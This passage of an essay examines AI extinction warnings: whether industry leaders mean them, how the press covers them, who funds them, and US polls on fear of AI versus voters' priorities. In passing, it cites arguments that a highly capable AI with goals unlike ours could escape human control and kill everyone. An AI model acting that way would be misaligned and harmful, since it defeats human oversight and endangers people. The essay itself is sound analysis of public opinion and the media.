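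The warnings also predate the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was not yet selling a chatbot, although he was about to start a company that would need money and staff.

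This history is a problem for Philip Ball's Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, whose subtitle describes AI doom as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company. He also suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth. If so, its leaders are mistaken, which is a different fault from using fear to sell their products.

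Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement that produced many of these warnings and is now one of its fiercest critics. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres writes that the founders of the big AI companies began with a vision of utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT. Torres has no wish to flatter the companies, so this is useful evidence that their founders meant what they said.

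Resignations are another sign of sincerity, because people who leave give up pay and influence. Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon's case is less clear. Karl Bode objected in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and spoke up after making "a small fortune". A resignation is stronger evidence of someone's beliefs if they also give up their shares, since they would otherwise profit from a warning that raised the company's value.

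### Rules that suit large firms

Warnings could also benefit large AI companies by leading to stricter regulation. These companies can afford licences and safety tests that would ruin a start-up, so they may gain from strict rules even though they have to follow them. Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage.

ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI on 14 September 2026. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Jorge Bonilla (2026) wrote for the conservative site NewsBusters that "the Elitist Media" seemed to have launched a campaign for regulatory capture. In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, published at Hot Air, Beege Welborn (2026) also suspected coordination. Bode, who is not a conservative, also expects the industry to use the panic to get protectionist laws.

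AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, thinks the companies want weaker rules. Its article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a politician who cited the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The writer compares the companies to Big Tobacco but doubts that their chief executives met in secret to plan this, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

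Strict rules that shut out competitors and voluntary rules that bind nobody are opposite outcomes. If critics count both as proof that the warnings are self-serving, no outcome could prove the critics wrong.

A 2024 California bill, Senate Bill 1047, provides a partial test. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition shows that they did not welcome every safety rule. But the bill spared small developers, so a large company that wanted to burden small rivals would have had no reason to support it.

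Weiss-Blatt and colleagues worry instead that frightened politicians will use regulation to suppress useful inventions, whoever makes them. They report that state legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. Those totals cover every concern about AI, from faked videos to extinction, so they can't show which concern moved the legislators.

### How to tell sincerity from salesmanship

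What executives say in private would be better evidence of whether they believe their warnings than what they tell reporters. If they do believe them, they should have expressed the same fears to colleagues, including before they had anything to sell. Documents for investors would also help. If a company warns the public of extinction but leaves it out of the risks in its share prospectus, there is reason to doubt that it believes the warning.

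Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015 and signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." By September 2026 he was among the executives calling for a slowdown. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or adjusted his message to suit his audience. Researchers could compare the timing of these statements with OpenAI's fundraising, product launches and lobbying on bills.

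Promises to commit resources are the easiest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to control superintelligence and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Breaking the promise doesn't prove that the fear was fake, because competition can push even a frightened company forward, but keeping it would have been good evidence of sincerity.

### Credulous reporting

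Some critics blame reporters more than companies. In June 2023 Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count such coverage as part of a technopanic, meaning an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. The term covers justified fears as well as foolish ones. They acknowledge that algorithms "can pose real threats", but object to the use of fear to shut down debate.

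People who hold this view argue that editors have commercial reasons to exaggerate the risk. Steve Rose, an editor at The Guardian, reported that the newspaper's article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its article on best-case ones. An essay in the Financial Times about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared. Krueger's account of researchers and officials suggested that reporters might avoid the subject for fear of looking gullible. These figures cover only a few articles, but they give reporters a reason to write about it.

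Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has listed seven faults in coverage of AI. She accuses reporters of copying one another, treating science fiction as prediction and describing AI as if it had human motives. She also thinks they mislead readers by calling people who warn of doom "AI experts" and AI ethicists "critics" or "skeptics".

Reporters can also overstate support for the AI extinction scenario if they assume that everyone who signs an open letter about AI expects extinction. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. According to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line".

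Weiss-Blatt's larger complaint is that the press seldom explains who produces the warnings. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces them to two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, try to improve their reasoning and regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and many have made AI risk a priority. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work, but she doesn't ask them to denounce anyone.

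To show the network's reach, she quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. The remark also weakens the marketing objection, because it suggests that these leaders got the fear from the forum rather than inventing it to sell software.

Critics of the network put its spending at very different amounts:

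- In Techdirt's *2023*, an article on what she called the year of AI panic, Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014.
- Fortune (2025) gave her later figure of more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that somebody had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.
- The New York Post cited a claim by the Bull Moose Project that a network of donors had spent $5.9 billion. The blogger who discussed the story in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called it deceptive.

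The last figure is misleading because the network's central funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for unrelated causes such as global health. Even $1 billion is small compared with the hundreds of billions that Serazio says investors have put into AI since the spring of 2023. Still, a small field can depend heavily on a few donors. In 2021 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave $665.8 million in a single donation to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety the year before the center published the extinction statement.

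Some critics think the money reaches newsrooms. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from a partisan newsletter writer, claims that a fellowship run by the organisation Tarbell pays the salaries of AI reporters at Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and other outlets. Readers may well want to know that, but showing that the fellowship changes the coverage would require comparing the fellows' articles with their colleagues'. Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI published a milder complaint, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. Its writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public to find out which messages will turn it against AI.

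Bode thinks press laziness and ownership explain the coverage better than donors do. A story about killer software brings in clicks "without actually challenging wealth and power", he writes, whereas a story about corruption would upset the people who own the press. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, he complains that a week of coverage barely mentioned deregulation. Ball noticed a similar lack of curiosity on the BBC's *Newsnight*. When Hinton called a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." In France, Thibault Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), described the coverage as a journalistic failure that delighted the industry.

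Bode's main rebuttal is that software has not gained human awareness, but the people he criticises seldom say that AI would need it to cause a catastrophe. Tegmark wrote in 2023 that if superintelligence kills everyone, it will probably be because it "turned competent", with goals that differ from ours, and not because it became conscious. Bode grants that criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or dismantle an energy grid. Those would be catastrophic AI risks by the usual definition, so what he disputes is the prediction that AI will kill everyone by itself.

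Torres thinks reporters miss the ideology behind the warnings. Torres calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought that include transhumanism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. In Torres's account, their followers all hope that superintelligent AI will help people create or become a new species, colonise the universe and fill it with trillions of digital minds. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, group people who fear AI with people who promote it, because both believe that very powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

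The ideology affects what the warnings mean. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, he included anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Torres takes this to mean any event that prevents the utopia. On that reading, it could count as an existential catastrophe if people lived on contentedly but never left the planet. Newspaper readers will probably assume the phrase means that everyone dies.

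Yet Torres wants the press to cover extinction differently rather than less. Torres believes that even AI that did what these believers want would end the human species, by replacing it, and calls the situation urgent.

These facts about money and ideology don't settle whether the warnings are right. An argument that AI could escape human control depends on its premises, whoever paid for the research. But many warnings reach the public as a bare number, such as a 10% p(doom), and readers then have to trust the judgement of the person who gave it. If a hundred researchers all took their estimates from the same few forum posts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who formed their estimates independently.

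Concern extends beyond the people Weiss-Blatt describes. The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues covered language researchers who had published in their field's main venues, and a sizeable minority of them shared the worry. Reporters can also ask the critics Weiss-Blatt's questions. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Weiss-Blatt's two co-authors work for think tanks that favour light regulation of technology. Readers should know about these affiliations too, but they don't refute the critics' arguments, just as Buterin's donation doesn't refute Tegmark's.

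## The view that people have heard the warning but give it low priority

Some writers think that most Americans know about the danger and many believe in it, but that they care more about prices, immigration and health care. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) illustrates this attitude with a scene from September 2026. Someone reads that a senior safety researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten, perhaps mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

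If this view is right, the extra coverage that campaigners want would mostly repeat what people already know. Critics who expect the coverage to cause panic would also be wrong, since people can apparently expect a catastrophe and still go about their lives calmly.

The clearest evidence comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), because the same people answered questions about both extinction risk and their political priorities. The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

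That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else. Both percentages are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to make it a priority. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter could care a great deal about AI and still rank it third.

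### How many people fear extinction

The share of Americans who say AI might end humanity when pollsters ask them directly varies greatly with the question. SmarterArticles reports one poll by YouGov for Yahoo News and another by Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third, and Anadolu Agency's Turkish news story *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives that poll's sample size.

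| Poll | Sample | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
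| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 1,202 people | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The question uses the word "could", as did the 2022 survey of language researchers, so the 73% may include people who think the chance is tiny. That figure combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

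Public First's 63% also combines the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. SmarterArticles writes that the September warnings "did move the numbers", but its earlier figure, 53%, comes from YouGov, which asked a different question. The ten-point difference therefore can't show that anyone changed their mind.

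Poll results depend on sampling as well as wording. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys of American adults, all with random samples. He left out polls that use panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. YouGov also uses a panel that anyone can join, so its 53% deserves less trust. But Quinnipiac, which calls randomly generated phone numbers, found a higher level of concern, so poor sampling can't explain all of the fear.

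The five surveys in Roser's comparison, which ran between March and October 2026, were about AI in general. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. In its June survey, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. Ipsos found that 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The other two surveys, by Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also found more negative views than positive ones.

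Roser adds Quinnipiac's 73% as a separate finding and concludes that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair summary if "could" includes very small chances, but only about a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll expected a catastrophe.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.

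This majority existed long before the September warnings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63% held that view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May when it asked a similar question.

People can want AI to slow down without fearing extinction. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who said his main worry was losing his job. He pictured self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night.

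Attitudes also differ by politics and by country. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A national average doesn't show that difference. People outside the United States feel more positive about AI in general. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The evidence that people believe the warning but give it low priority is mainly American.

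### Whether people had heard the warning

There is less evidence that people have heard the warning than that they agree with it. A person who first hears the idea of extinction from AI in a pollster's question can still answer "very concerned". Pollsters don't seem to have asked people how much they had heard about the extinction warnings before the interview, so the claim that people have heard them is partly an assumption.

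*What does the public think about AI?*, a review of polls from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that awareness of AI itself was rising but uneven. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to science at Pew, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people have heard of AI but that it isn't "very front of mind". Pew therefore often lets people answer "not sure", and on some questions about a fifth of them do.

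Most people say AI is moving too fast, and this is probably not because polls without an "unsure" option led unsure respondents to pick that answer. In Pew's February survey, 16% were unsure, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, almost everyone chose one of the three answers about speed. More people than in Pew's survey said "about right" (27%) and "too slow" (8%), while the share who said "too fast" was almost the same. The two polls had different samples, but the comparison suggests that people who say "too fast" aren't mostly guessing.

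The timing of the rise in concern gives another clue. SmarterArticles describes concern in Pew's surveys as "rising steadily" from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. The yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) show something else:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |
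| 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became popular in that period, and campaigners published the open letter and the extinction statement, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the warnings and how much to ChatGPT. They suggest that many Americans became uneasy about AI in 2023 and have stayed that way.

### What people name without a prompt

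Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) gives the results of 1,200 telephone interviews conducted from 1 to 19 July 2026 with randomly chosen adults. The categories below include the most common answers and some that relate to AI or other disasters.

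| Problem named | Share in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government or poor leadership | 28% |
| Immigration | 12% |
| Economy in general | 11% |
| High cost of living or inflation | 11% |
| Healthcare | 4% |
| War in the Middle East | 3% |
| Wars in general or fear of war | 2% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | under 0.5% |
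| Cancer, diseases or viruses | under 0.5% |

Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", and fewer than six of the 1,200 people gave an answer that Gallup put there. That category also drew under 0.5% in May and June, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows it at 1% in August, September and October.

The category had already reached 1% in August, before Coxon resigned, so the autumn figures may not be a response to the extinction warnings. It had also been at 1% in April and, according to Gallup (2026), in December 2025. Changes this small can come from chance alone. In a sample of 1,200, six people make up 0.5%, which Gallup rounds up to 1%. If exactly 0.5% of Americans named technology every month, nearly half of Gallup's samples would include fewer than six such people, and the published figure would switch between "under 0.5%" and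 1% without any change in public opinion.

The technology category is a poor measure of concern about extinction. It can include someone worried about children's phones, while someone who fears losing a job to AI may be counted under unemployment. A voter who blames politicians for failing to regulate AI could be counted under poor leadership, a large category. The figures therefore don't show exactly how many people have AI in mind. Still, all answers about technology total at most 1%, so few people can be naming AI extinction as the main problem.

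Americans now seldom name AI, pandemics or nuclear war, the three dangers that the extinction statement of 2023 grouped together. In Gallup's October poll, 1% named technology and 2% named wars in general or fear of war, and only part of that 2% can be fear of nuclear war. In July, under 0.5% named diseases. If these figures proved that people ignore AI, they would prove the same about nuclear war.

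People do name a danger once it happens. War in the Middle East made up under 0.5% of answers in February 2026, 5% in March and 8% in April, before falling back to 3% in July. People have warned of a comparable event caused by AI, but none has happened.

### Why prompted and open questions give different answers

Quinnipiac asks people about AI directly, whereas Gallup asks them to name problems themselves. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but people usually stop after one or two. Its July answers added up to 133%, or about 1.3 per person. Someone whose fourth-greatest worry is AI would tell Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" but not mention AI to Gallup.

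People can also say they are concerned about every harm in a survey, so their concern about one harm doesn't show how much priority they give it. In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans about possible harms from technology, and 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 14% were very concerned. YouGov asked about any technology, not just AI, so the 41% doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's 73%. The ranking of the harms is more useful than the percentages, because the same people judged them all at the same time and put extinction well below the familiar ones.

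The wording of Gallup's question also makes people less likely to name extinction. The question is about "this country" and "today", while extinction would affect the whole world and most people who fear AI catastrophe expect it later. Someone could answer "inflation" without contradicting a belief that AI will probably kill everyone in twenty years.

Asking people to rank a list of issues partly avoids this problem, because they can choose AI without having to think of it themselves. Voters surveyed by The Argument still left it out of their top two issues. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in a Gallup poll shortly before the November elections.

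The list of problems in a survey can also mislead. In March 2026, Gallup asked people how much they worried about each of sixteen domestic problems. Healthcare came first, with 61% worried a great deal, and AI was not on the list. SmarterArticles takes the omission as a sign of how little the public worries about AI, but Gallup wrote the list, so respondents had no chance to choose AI.

When pollsters don't make people choose between issues, most people rate the danger as important. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who give these answers have some concern about AI, and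 they give it low priority only in the sense that they seldom raise it themselves and prefer other issues when they have to choose.

Personal experience probably explains much of this ranking. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which asked the same kind of open question in 107 countries, concludes that everyday experience shapes people's answers more than outside indicators alone. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first. Americans regularly buy groceries and see politicians argue, but they have never experienced an AI catastrophe.

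Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this to *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the court did it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that people won't make AI a higher priority without a crisis. That would be a bad way to learn about a danger that might leave nobody to respond, although a smaller disaster could also change opinion.

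### What voters acted on

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on a different danger from AI, the building of data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of them meant to restrict construction. The industry won only one of the votes, in Harwood, North Dakota.

In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found weaker opposition in February and March, when 49% opposed a data centre in their area, 21% favoured one and about three in ten took neither side.

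People worry about electricity even when they are asked about AI in general. In a poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, 24% said blackouts, and 21% said job loss.

The votes fit the idea that people act on harms they can see, such as a higher bill or a building site down the road. Voting was also easy, because people already at the polling station only had to mark one more line, and the result could stop a particular project. No town could hold a similar vote on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should build superintelligence. Part of the difference in how people respond to the two harms may therefore come from whether they have a direct way to act, rather than from their priorities.

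Some voters may have opposed a data centre because they feared what the AI running in it could become. Electricity and water are the top concerns in polls on data centres, but people can have more than one reason for their vote, and ballots don't record them. These voters are also a poor sample of the country, because the measures appeared in places where people already felt strongly enough to get them onto the ballot.

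In July, hardly any Americans named energy or technology when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Four months later, voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. An issue can therefore rank near the bottom of Gallup's list and still decide local elections. So a score of 1% or less for technology doesn't prove that Americans would refuse to act on catastrophic AI risk if they were given a way to.

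SmarterArticles argues that if half the population really expected AI to destroy humanity, there would be enormous petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. Instead, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. The gap is striking, but the march took place in Britain and the fears were reported in American polls. People may also stay at home because they doubt that a march will change what a company does, and many who fear nuclear war have never joined one either.

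Americans' policy preferences suggest another reason for their calm. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most people may see catastrophic AI risk as something to regulate carefully, like aircraft safety, and expect someone else to handle it. But they have little faith in the people in charge. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

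### Whether people know that others are worried

People might also stay quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but believe that few others share it. Someone who fears extinction but expects friends to laugh may never mention it, and the friends may be silent for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety had something like this in mind in 2023, when it said its statement was meant to make experts' concern common knowledge.

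Researchers could test this quite easily by asking people how concerned they are about AI ending humanity, and then what share of other Americans they think are concerned. If the average guess were 30% and the true figure were 73%, people would be badly underestimating how many others are concerned.

No study seems to have done this for AI extinction. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Their list of topics includes healthcare, security, education and self-driving cars, but not what people think others believe. They were surprised that artificial general intelligence was "almost absent" from the studies. They finished collecting studies in March 2025, so newer work could have filled the gap.

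Public First came fairly close in September 2026, when it asked whether AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings. About half of Americans said yes. But the question is only about a few executives, and someone could think they are sincere and still believe that nobody else is worried.

Pluralistic ignorance may not explain much. Newspapers and broadcasters have reported plenty of polls showing that most Americans are worried, so people have had chances to learn that others share their worry. Gallup also interviews people by telephone, away from friends who might laugh at them. But few people read polls closely, and someone who never hears neighbours mention AI may not think of it when Gallup calls.

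Campaigners would benefit from knowing whether people underestimate one another's concern about AI. If they do, publishing the true figures might be enough to get them talking, but another poll won't make AI a higher priority for people who already know that most Americans are worried.

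## How much the press covered AI catastrophe before September 2026

Researchers have counted newspaper coverage of AI going back to 1986. They found that reporters came to write far more about AI and its dangers, especially after 2022, but that only a small part of this coverage was about catastrophe.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected the more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate how optimistic each one was about AI. The raters also marked which hopes and fears from a list each paragraph expressed, including the fear that humans would lose control of AI.

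Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. According to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the study, AI's share of the newspaper's articles more than quadrupled from 2009 to 2016. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s. Yet the readers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year in a newspaper that published around 100,000 articles annually. People can use the same data to argue either that the press exaggerates the danger or that it ignores it.

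Some of the 231 mentions were probably mistakes, because a paragraph counted even if only one reader marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs marked for concern about military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express that concern. But the count also leaves out some paragraphs about extinction, because the readers had a separate label for a "singularity" in which AI replaces or kills humans.

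### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

A few well-known people made AI catastrophe a subject in the British press. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) starts the story in earnest in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees and two others set up a centre at Cambridge to study threats to the human species. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and two other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn readers of the Independent about highly intelligent machines. They wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". From 2015 British newspapers mentioned Musk more often, alongside Rees and Bostrom.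 Fast and Horvitz list "doomsday" among the keywords most closely tied to New York Times articles on AI between 2010 and 2015.

On 8 June 2023 Nerlich searched Nexis, a news database, for items that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from around 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007. That averages about one a month for the whole British press, although they were not spread evenly. She describes the discussion as exploding in 2023.

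A search like this can show that newspapers were covering a subject and roughly when their interest grew, but it is a poor measure of how much they covered it. It misses articles that say AI could wipe out humanity without using the phrase "existential risk", and it includes articles that use the phrase about climate change and mention AI only in passing. It also includes articles that quote people playing down the danger. One that Nerlich found quotes Rees, in September 2022, as saying, "We're more likely to suffer from human stupidity than artificial intelligence." Calculating what share of coverage the 200 represent would also require the total number of articles in the same newspapers.

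### The year before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. The three newspapers published very few until 2015. The number then climbed to a peak in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023.

They also had three graduate students read and classify 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, during the dip. Of these, 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings, such as systems that were clumsy or fell short of earlier promises. About a quarter raised bias or inequality, and about a quarter raised power and regulation. About 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or AI as a runaway train. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass job losses. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly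 appeared, and writers who used them were mostly criticising hype.

Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present, partly because reporters were writing about existing products. The tone was cautious rather than excited. Benefits were more prominent than drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and drawbacks were more prominent in 37%.

The complaint that leading newspapers left out AI catastrophe is close to true for that year. In May and June 2022, the last two months of the sample, language researchers were answering the survey on nuclear-scale catastrophe, and a sizeable minority of them called it plausible. A reader of the three newspapers would hardly have known that any researchers held this view.

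The study came out in 2026, but all 208 articles date from before ChatGPT, so it can't show that the press has been calm since. Its result fits with older research. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of five American newspapers, which found that their AI coverage from 2009 to 2018 was mainly about business and technology.

### ChatGPT and the spring of 2023

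OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, more than a thousand academics, politicians and technology executives signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time that a pause was not enough and that people should shut the work down. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the beginning of May, and the extinction statement followed at the end of the month. On the day Nerlich ran her search, many newspapers were reporting that an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had said AI could become powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

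Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news articles that mentioned AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with those in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, leaving out those that require a subscription. The sites included the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India.

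They then used software to label the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described. The software labelled the verb "warn", for example, as a warning. The researchers compared how often labels connected with danger, crime, weapons and deception appeared in the two periods. Two of them also read 200 sentences with these labels from each period and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. Ranges in the table show the two readers' separate results.

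| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with any language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

Warnings grew the most, to as much as three times their earlier share of the language about AI. Reporters were quoting experts and political leaders more often, and many of these people were issuing warnings at the time, which helps explain the increase.

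Much of the new alarm was not about catastrophe. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute it largely to fraud and other abuses, such as convincing scam emails and cheating in exams. The other main cause was vague talk of "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain what might happen. A reader could take such phrases to mean extinction, biased software or anything in between.

Their sample also ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes almost none of the coverage of that statement. The rise in warnings had begun before the statement was published.

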